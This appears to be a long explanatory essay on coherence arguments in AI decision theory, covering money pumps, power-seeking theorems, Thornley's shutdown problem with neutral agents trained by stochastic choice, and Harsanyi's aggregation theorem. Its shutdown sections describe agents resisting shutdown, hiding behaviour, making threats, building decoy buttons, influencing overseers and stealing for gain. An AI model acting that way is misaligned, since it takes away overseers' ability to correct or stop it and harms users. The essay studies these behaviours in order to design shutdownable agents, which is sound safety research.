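Suppose you prefer $1 million for sure to a coin flip for $3 million, because the flip might leave you with nothing. You also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since you could easily end up with nothing either way. These preferences violate independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

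Suppose you hold a ticket that gives you a two-in-three chance of getting a coin flip for $3 million and otherwise nothing, so you have a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. An exploiter offers to leave you alone for $1. If you refuse and then get the coin flip, he will offer you $1 million for it before the coin is tossed, and you know you would accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives you a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and you would rather keep your original ticket and be $1 poorer. So you pay, although you could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

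This pump needs fewer assumptions than most, but it only rules out agents whose strict preference between two options reverses when we mix both with a third. The expected-utility theorem needs a stronger version of independence, which also rules out agents who become indifferent after the mixing. To rule out those agents, Gustafsson uses completeness, transitivity and a principle about making one possible prize slightly worse.

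You would save your dollar if you could decide now to refuse the $1 million later, and then follow through. Gustafsson thinks refusing would be irrational, because when the time comes you prefer the $1 million and should consider only the options still open. He treats the ability to bind yourself as a further option, which the original problem doesn't include and which might be expensive.

That may be right about people, but a machine might choose a complete policy at the start and carry it out without reconsidering. It would refuse both offers, and nobody could pump it, even though it violates independence. So the pump supports a prediction only about machines that choose again at each step, and whether a machine does that depends on how someone builds it.

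### Continuity

Continuity has the weakest support. Gustafsson's example is someone who likes two candy bars better than one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. This person will pay a fixed amount, a penny in Bales's version, to avoid a 10% risk of death, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end.

The person isn't guaranteed a loss here, because the penny always buys a little less danger. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money-pump argument, and adds a principle against giving up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He finds this principle compelling, but less clearly so than the rule against paying for what you could keep for free.

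Bales doubts that advanced AI would follow the further principle. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay to reduce any chance of it. Someone could try to exploit this by promising an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the system would have to compare this with other uses of the £100, and since the person might be lying, paying them probably wouldn't be the best use.

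So the first premise strictly fails for continuity, even if all the other pumps work. This is a small problem for the coherence argument, because mathematical models exist for agents that satisfy the other axioms without continuity. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as modellers in other fields do. Completeness matters more, because the arguments for transitivity, the stronger version of independence and continuity all rely on it.

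### The pump for completeness

Suppose a system that books holidays has no preference between a lake cabin and a city flat. It prefers the cabin with free breakfast to the cabin without, but it still has no preference between the cabin with breakfast and the flat. If it were indifferent between the original two options, adding breakfast would make it prefer the cabin. Philosophers call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

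The system holds the cabin with breakfast (A+). Someone offers the flat (B) in exchange, and since the system doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. Someone then offers the cabin without breakfast (A) for B, and again it may accept. If it accepts both trades, it has lost its breakfast and gained nothing.

In the pump for cyclic preferences, the robot's preferences required it to pay. Here, the system's preferences permit both trades but don't require either. If it stops after the first, the exploiter has only swapped a flat for a cabin.

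Thornley proposes that a system with gaps in its preferences should never take an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the system can't take A, so it keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between A and B.

The rule never conflicts with the system's preferences if the system knows all the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose there were a conflict. The system has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the system prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. A system that looked ahead would have kept X, because giving it up could only lead to something worse.

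Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that doesn't depend on the system happening to accept. The system again holds the cabin with breakfast, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping when the system accepts one:

1. He will go away for $1.
2. He will go away for $2.
3. He will swap the flat for the cabin.
4. He will swap the flat for the cabin and charge $1.

Suppose the system still can't compare the cabin with the flat after these small charges. It might then accept or refuse the fourth offer. If it refuses the third, it risks paying $1 for a flat it could have had for free, and at best it gets the cabin, which it doesn't prefer to the flat. A cautious system therefore accepts the third offer. Refusing the second offer then means getting the flat, which the system can't compare with the cabin less $2, so it might accept the second offer. If it refuses the first, it risks paying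 $2 instead of $1, again with no chance of an outcome it prefers, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1.

Thornley's rule stops this pump too. A system that has refused the free flat can't take the flat for $1, and one that has refused to pay $1 can't pay $2. If it refuses the first offer, it will get either the cabin or the flat for free, so it has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you should stick to your plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He agrees that it would block his argument but doesn't think rationality requires it. By the fourth offer, the free flat is no longer available. If the system has no preference between the cabin and the flat for $1, it is unclear why it should matter that the flat was free a moment ago.

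Whether an agent's past choices should affect what it chooses now is a fair question about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. A programmer can have a system keep a list of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than an option on the list, whether or not a philosopher would call this honouring sunk costs. To show that advanced AI will have complete preferences, we would need a reason to think that it won't follow such a rule. Bales nevertheless suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if our aim is to model how AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

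Unexpected events pose a more practical difficulty for the rule. Suppose the system gives up the cabin with breakfast for the flat, and then the flat floods. It can now choose only the cabin without breakfast or no holiday. Both are worse than what it gave up, so the rule forbids either choice. A designer would have to add an exception for unexpected events, and an exploiter who could arrange such events might be able to use that exception. Thornley answers that such losses come from ignorance, and that agents with complete preferences suffer them too.

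Another critic objected that the rule complicates the theory. Dropping one assumption about preferences means adding foresight, backward reasoning and a special policy, which suggested to the critic that expected-utility maximisation is the simpler pattern for capable agents to converge on. Thornley accepted that this was the trade-off, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, so it may behave very differently from a maximiser.

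Whether the holiday system can be described as maximising expected utility depends on what counts as an outcome. The system sometimes swaps A+ for B and sometimes B for A, but never A+ for A. No utility function over bookings allows this. The first swap requires B to have at least as much utility as A+, and the second requires A to have at least as much as B, so A would have at least as much as A+. But if the outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction gives a utility function for this system, as it does for any other. The system is therefore a counterexample to the first premise only if outcomes are defined as bookings.

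### How strong the pressure is

Even if no theorem forces a system to be coherent, it may still face pressure to become so. Grace argues that Shah's observation matters less in practice than it seems to. It shows that any behaviour is possible for a maximiser, but we want to know which behaviour is likely. And a system may have conflicting preferences inside it even if we could explain its behaviour with some utility function.

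In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Although we could say the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, it has a reason to change if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and keep their money, but weighs these aims inconsistently from one choice to the next.

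Under this pressure, the system might correct itself, its designers might correct it or select a more consistent version, or more coherent competitors might outdo it. Grace expects the result to resemble the original system with less internal conflict. A creature that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one precise sequence of trades. A system that wastes less effort working against itself will usually pursue its goals more effectively, which makes it at least slightly more dangerous if those goals are bad.

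This argument needs a way to identify preferences that doesn't just read them off behaviour. Grace suggests looking for conflicting internal mechanisms, and compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to move eventually. A critic replied that Grace identifies which mechanisms count as preferences by the outcomes they tend to produce, which brings back the problem of choosing a description. I think the comparison still works despite this objection for systems whose workings we can partly inspect, but it helps little if we can only see what the system does.

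Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and most people still fail the Allais test. It may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences. AI Impacts similarly concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence on systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed.

Bales gives reasons to expect the pressure to be weak. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. The boards survive, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about the agent's faulty preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could often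 use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed enough picture of the world, and effort spent removing inconsistencies could have gone into other work, such as understanding financial markets. A system with cyclic preferences may not prefer to have a coherent successor. If it prefers evening to morning and the successor ranks morning first, the successor will pay to change from evening to morning, which the original system ranks lower.

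Bales concludes that we shouldn't expect systems to be fully immune to exploitation. They would only tend to approximate expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that they meet often or in which people are likely to exploit them. This claim is much weaker than the original conclusion, but it is easier to believe, and an engineer could test it.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors question whether designers should want coherence. Their 2025 paper "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that human values may be impossible to put on a single scale. They also point out that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A perfectly coherent system can have terrible goals, so making a system coherent is at best a small part of making it safe.

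### Does training remove the odd preferences?

Yudkowsky has more recently returned to Shah's argument in a comment on the original post, saying that it misses how the coherence argument works in practice. He argues that in almost any reinforcement-learning environment where reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will score poorly. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. He thinks this is also why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

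Another commenter replied that this is two arguments, one that a system will care about outcomes and another that a capable system that cares about outcomes will behave like a consistent maximiser. Shah's point was that the second doesn't establish the first. Yudkowsky had argued for the first on the grounds that developers train systems on long tasks and reward them for results. The commenter agreed that this was a good reason and expected powerful AI to care mostly about outcomes, but called that reason a prediction about developers, not a consequence of coherence.

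To show that the first argument matters, the commenter imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care how much play money they finish with and only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers. They would ignore obvious opportunities for profit. A third participant answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. That is true if some players want money and the others need it to keep playing, but these are assumptions about the market that don't follow from the axioms.

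Both sides expect training on results to produce systems that pursue results, and they differ mainly over whether this is part of the coherence argument. Separating the effects of training from that argument is useful to an engineer because she can change what she rewards. If she grades the robot only on the final delivery, circular routes will score lower. If she also rewards it for following a prescribed procedure, it may come to prefer following that procedure, and training will preserve this preference even though it isn't about the final state.

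Training also corrects only the faults that show up in training. Bales notes that we should expect a system to approximate a maximiser mostly in environments like its training environments. A robot that has learned never to drive in circles may still have cyclic preferences between charging slots if no one offered it trades between them during training.

### From maximising to seeking power

People who use the coherence argument often add that a system that maximises expected utility will gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Given Shah's construction, this doesn't follow without some restriction on the utility function. Bales mentions restricting it to goals that range widely over space and time and are hard to satisfy. For example, a system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would have a use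 for more resources and a reason to survive.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

A small example shows where the "most" comes from. A robot can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among nine others. Suppose we assign any ten different utilities to the ten final states in every possible order. The highest utility goes to "off" in one tenth of these assignments, and in the other nine tenths the robot does best by staying on. These fractions are the same whichever ten utilities we use, provided we count every assignment equally.

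The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require this way of counting. The result also depends on what we treat as an outcome. Suppose the robot sends three commands, each 0 or 1, and a first command of 0 switches it off. The later commands then have no effect, but a log still records them. There are eight possible logs, of which four begin with 0 and four with 1. If we treat the logs as outcomes and assign eight different utilities to them in every possible order, half of the assignments favour switching off and half favour staying on, so the tendency to stay on disappears.

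Developers also don't choose reward functions at random. If a company gives its robot a large reward for switching off on request, the robot's reward function may be one of the few that favour switching off, and it then doesn't matter how rare such functions are. To apply the power-seeking result to a real system, we need evidence that training produces goals about final states, and that those goals resemble the majority of the reward functions counted.

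## Designing agents with incomplete preferences

A theorem can also guide a designer who dislikes its conclusion. If a set of axioms implies that a machine will interfere with its off switch, then a machine that leaves the switch alone must violate at least one of them, and the designer can look for an axiom that a useful machine could violate. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls this kind of work "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build ones that do. The aim here is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

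### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what follows if the press does or doesn't happen. By the First Theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The theorem has six conditions:

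- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to evaluate its options now.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
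- Transitivity.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this conclusion. The Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare among those that satisfy option set independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent that satisfies these conditions has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

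Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it discovers five facts to a long run in which it discovers four. We want it to have no preference between either long run and a short run that ends in shutdown.

1. By completeness, having no preference means being exactly indifferent. So the agent is indifferent between the five-fact run and the short run, and between the short run and the four-fact run.
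2. By transitivity, it is then indifferent between five facts and four.
3. But it prefers five, so it can't lack a preference in both comparisons.

Thornley considers a case where short and long runs can each produce zero to five facts. At most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run can be ties, so the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30. So an agent that cares how well it does its job will usually also care whether the shutdown button is pressed.

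The Third Theorem keeps the Second Theorem's conditions and adds that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. If the agent is also patient, meaning that it will accept less utility now for more later, it will sometimes sacrifice utility to prevent or cause a later shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first may give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

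Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem leaves out requests. A dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk may still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent to having ignored one. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe, but it is less useful to a designer who wants the shutdown button to work even if training has failed to give the agent that respect.

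### Choosing which axiom to drop

For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent from interfering with the button. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would handle simple decisions under uncertainty badly.

Training an aversion to manipulating the button looks more promising. But a capable agent could also hide its behaviour, mislead people, make threats or build a decoy button. A designer can train against each trick she thinks of, but she won't know whether the aversion covers the others or is strong enough to hold when the agent could gain a lot by breaking it. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to a press. This violates option set independence, but other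 researchers found ways in which such agents are still unsafe to shut down.

Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes, and then explored dropping completeness. Continuity is another condition that could be dropped. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game in which a machine assists a person. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity, because they allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.

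### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, where a run's length is the time until shutdown. "Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

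It may sound as if this agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that outside a simple test environment, a competent agent gives every possible length some probability whatever it does. It therefore chooses between lotteries that contain all the same lengths, and the question is whether it will give anything up to make some lengths more likely. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley proves that an agent that follows the same principle and has no preferences between lengths will be neutral, which means that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

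In Thornley's example, an agent that has learned to care only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length, and allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns. Thornley expects most real cases to look like this, because resisting uses time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goals. In exceptional cases, the agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the button, or it might take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips.

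Neutrality doesn't determine which action to choose when one is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length, so that each length has its own utility function. With a few further conditions, the agent chooses the action with the highest total utility across lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. If it can either earn $1 now and nothing later, or invest and earn only $3 later, the totals across early and late shutdown are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Thornley compares this to how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment. You could still make long-term plans, but you wouldn't spend anything on staying alive.

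### Rewarding a varied choice

To train this pattern, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have an agent play the same game many times with no memory of earlier runs. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent chose this time, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coins the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, and the power of λ lowers the reward for repeating a length.

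With two runs, two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything it can earns about 1.95 if it chooses the same length twice and 2.05 if it chooses each length once. It can't plan to choose each length once because it doesn't know which run it is in. The best it can do is toss a coin in each run, which earns 2.00 on average. A random policy can be the only optimal one here because the agent lacks the memory it would need to follow a better deterministic policy.

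Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy maximising expected reward over a series of two or more runs collects as much as possible for each length and chooses all lengths equally often.

They tested the method in nine gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In the main one, the board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a run lasts four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, and collects the 2 in short runs and the 3 in long ones. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn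 to collect coins well.

These agents were simple enough to store a separate policy entry for every situation. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks would behave the same way on boards they had never seen. They trained the networks on 976 boards with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar games and tested it on 1,000 new ones with larger coin values.

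| System and reward | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, varied-length | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, varied-length | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| Language model, varied-length | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The ordinary PPO and A2C agents did better than the others on the training boards but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the other agents from fitting the training boards too closely. The language model trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button and took the larger coin all 1,000 times. The model trained with the varied-length reward did this 436 times and left the button alone and took the smaller coin the other 564 times. This second model took considerably longer to reach full usefulness.

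In a further test, closer to the real problem, the language model saw 100 prompts in which it could either influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced oversight, or preserve oversight and receive more reward for any given length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the other model 47%. This is a large drop, but a neutral agent should never have influenced the overseer, and a model that had merely learned to pick at random between two reasonable answers would do so about 50% of the time. Cullen and colleagues plan to test separately whether agents trained this way follow Thornley's rule when outcomes are uncertain.

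### The cost in usefulness

Thorstad argues that neutral agents incur a high "safety tax" that the usefulness score doesn't measure. In the main gridworld, an agent that presses the button half the time collects 2.5 on average, while one that always presses it collects 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the largest coin were worth 30, they would collect 16 and 30. The loss can grow without limit, although with two possible run lengths it is never more than half of what the other agent collects. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but they don't use that measure because it would reward a preference for longer runs.

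Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid their taxes. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and answers that such reasoning fails because people prefer paying and staying safe to not paying and suffering the consequences. A neutral agent has no such preference between lengths, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

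A neutral agent's user may still lose out. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing. This is a good remedy for a small theft, but it won't help if the agent does something irreversible before anyone shuts it down.

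### Whether the gaps would last

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent might also fill the gaps in its own preferences. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents that can make contracts with each other. Suppose there are two subagents, and each can veto any trade. In one trade, the first would gain 10 and the second would lose 1. In another, the reverse would happen. Each subagent vetoes the trade in which it would lose. But if a coin toss will decide which trade they are offered, each expects to gain 4.5 by agreeing in advance to accept either. Agreements like this set a rate of exchange between the subagents' goals, which makes the agent's preferences more complete.

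Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the claim that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies. The rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down offers similar protection. This protection removes one reason for an agent to complete its preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay incomplete.

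Thornley notes that neutral agents face another pressure because they violate independence. Suppose option X pays $1 if shutdown is early (80% likely) and $6 if it is late, while Y pays $1 if it is early (20% likely) and $5 if it is late. A neutral agent prefers X. Now mix each option half and half with a third that always pays $1 and ends late. If shutdown is late, the mixture with X pays about $1.83 on average and the mixture with Y about $2.78, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y. This reversal could give it a reason to change its preferences or bind itself in advance, possibly in ways that make it resist shutdown. Thornley expects this to be difficult and to take significant resources. A neutral agent would also use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people could probably notice and stop.

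Further training by the developer may be a more immediate threat. The ordinary reward in these experiments produced agents with a neutrality of 0, so a company that switched back to it would reward the preference it had tried to remove. Thornley hopes neutrality will be easier to instil reliably than good values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues say this still needs testing.

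### Describing the agent as complete after all

Thornley and colleagues say that an agent with these gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility. This is true if each outcome is a single run, described by its length and the coins collected. The language model kept choosing at random between short and long runs when the coin values changed, although it always took the better coin for a given length. If it had been exactly indifferent between two runs, improving one of them would have made it choose that one.

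If an outcome is a whole series of runs, however, we can describe the ideal agent as having complete preferences. The training reward gives each series a single number, and the agent maximises expected reward as far as its lack of memory allows. Thornley points out that even the agent's preferences between lotteries become complete in deployment, because it can rank any two options with the same possible run lengths and expects to face only such options. We could also describe it as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

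These descriptions fit the same choices in training, but they suggest different behavior in new situations. An agent that wanted a high reward for the series might try to find out which run it was in, so that it could alternate between lengths. A neutral agent would have no reason to do this.

Redescription therefore weakens the claim that an agent must have incomplete preferences to be safe to shut down, because that claim depends on what we count as an outcome. But the Second Theorem still constrains design once a designer has decided to judge her agent by single runs. It implies that no complete and transitive ranking of those runs can make the agent care about its work and also have no preference about when it stops. This gives her a reason to replace an ordinary reward for each run with one that depends on the lengths of earlier runs, which produces a different agent however we describe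 its preferences.

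## When a group's choice must maximise a weighted sum

A machine that several people share needs a single ranking of outcomes made from theirs. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that three conditions settle the form of this ranking:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
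- The group's preferences between the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Pareto indifference alone doesn't make the group benevolent. A group that gave every member a weight of −1 would be indifferent whenever they all were, and would otherwise work against them. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives stronger conditions that prevent this. If the group must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, no weight has to be negative, but some may be zero. Strong Pareto adds that if at least one member also strictly prefers the first lottery, so does the group, which gives everyone a positive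 weight.

The weights may still not be unique. If two people have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 3 and −1. The weights are unique (apart from a common factor) only if each person prefers one of some pair of options between which everyone else is indifferent.

### Where the sum comes from

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum by replacing prospects with equally good ones, and the same method works for the delivery robot. Suppose Ann and Bob share the robot and each is waiting for a parcel. For each of them, a parcel today has utility 1 and a lost parcel has utility 0. A parcel tomorrow has utility 0.7 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob. On the group's scale, two parcels today have utility 1 and two lost parcels have utility 0. Suppose the group also assigns utility 0.5 to one parcel arriving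 today and the other getting lost, no matter whose arrives.

If Ann's parcel comes tomorrow and Bob's gets lost, the group's utility must be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Ann is indifferent between getting her parcel tomorrow and a 70% chance of getting it today, and Bob loses his either way, so the group is indifferent too. By the same reasoning, the group's utility is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if Bob's parcel comes tomorrow and Ann's gets lost.

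The group's utility for both parcels coming tomorrow follows from comparing two coin flips. In the first, both parcels come tomorrow on heads and both are lost on tails. In the second, Ann's comes tomorrow and Bob's is lost on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Each person has an even chance of getting their parcel tomorrow in either flip, so the group must be indifferent between the flips. The second flip has a group utility of half of 0.35 + 0.2. The first has half the group's utility for both parcels coming tomorrow, so that utility must be 0.55, which equals 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4.

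Comparing the two flips involves an ethical commitment. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the flip in which Ann and Bob win or lose together. Pareto indifference rules out this preference for the group if neither Ann nor Bob has it.

The derivation also assumes that any result for Ann can occur alongside any result for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) attributes the variety of later proofs to a mistake in the original.

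One standard proof is geometric and doesn't need this assumption. Each pair of lotteries gives a point in three-dimensional space, whose coordinates are how much better the first lottery is than the second for Ann, for Bob and for the group. Mixing lotteries averages their expected utilities, so the points for all pairs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the group must agree whenever Ann and Bob do, no point can lie in the region where Ann's and Bob's numbers are zero or more and the group's is negative. That region is also convex, so by the separating-hyperplane theorem we can fit a plane between the two sets.

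Swapping the two lotteries reverses all three signs, so the opposite of each point is also one of the points. If all the points are on one side of the plane, they must therefore lie in it. With finitely many outcomes, we can choose a plane whose equation gives the group's number as a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. Neither weight is negative, because the forbidden region lies entirely on one side of the plane.

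### Whether the sum adds up welfare

Harsanyi thought his aggregation theorem provided a new basis for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, calling it "primarily a representation theorem". His objection, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) explain in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, is that nothing in the theorem connects von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to how well off anyone is.

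Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives Ann and Bob 5 units of welfare each, and another gives Ann 10 and Bob none. Total welfare is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second. A group that maximises total utility satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, yet it isn't utilitarian, because it gives priority to people who are worse off.

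John Weymark developed a related objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991, republished online as Weymark 2012). Even the sum is a convention, like the average in the delivery robot's case, because we can replace each person's utilities with any other numbers that keep the same order. The group's preferences stay the same, but its utility need not be a weighted sum of the new numbers.

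One reply is that welfare had no definite quantity to begin with. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. John Broome suggests using choices under risk to define how much better one life is than another. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that if "well-being" is indeterminate in this way, Harsanyi defended utilitarianism as far as anyone coherently could. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Broome's version of the reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it answers the normative question.

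Fleurbaey and Mongin instead start with an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of lotteries. They assume this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Total welfare and a weighted sum of utilities then both represent the observer's ranking of sure outcomes. If people's situations vary enough, both can do so only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. Any other observer who satisfies the conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

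The proof is sound, but its main assumption fails in the square-root example. The utilitarian is indifferent between 5 units each and 10 for either person alone. A weighted sum of square roots is indifferent about which person gets all 10 only if the two weights are equal, and with equal weights it prefers 5 each. So if people are cautious about their own welfare, a utilitarian must give up one of the conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin would answer that this is a reason to question the conditions, which is different from Sen's complaint that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

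The theorem connects a group's attitude to risk with its attitude to inequality. If everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way, a group that is neutral about risks to one person's welfare must also be neutral about inequality between people, and one that is cautious about risk must favour the worse off. A designer who has only satisfaction ratings from 1 to 10 can't use the theorem to justify adding them up, because she also needs to know how people would choose between gambles over outcomes with those ratings.

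### Who sets the weights

Suppose a second designer measures Ann's utility from 0 to 10, so that a parcel tomorrow is worth 7 to her, and leaves Bob's scale alone. To keep the group's ranking the same, she must cut Ann's weight from 0.5 to 0.05. If she leaves both weights at 0.5, she can say as truthfully as the first designer that she weighted Ann and Bob equally, but the robot will behave differently. Under the original scales, it chooses to bring Bob's parcel today over Ann's tomorrow, because their weighted utilities are 0.5 and 0.35. Under the new scales, it chooses Ann's, because hers is now 3.5 and Bob's is still 0.5.

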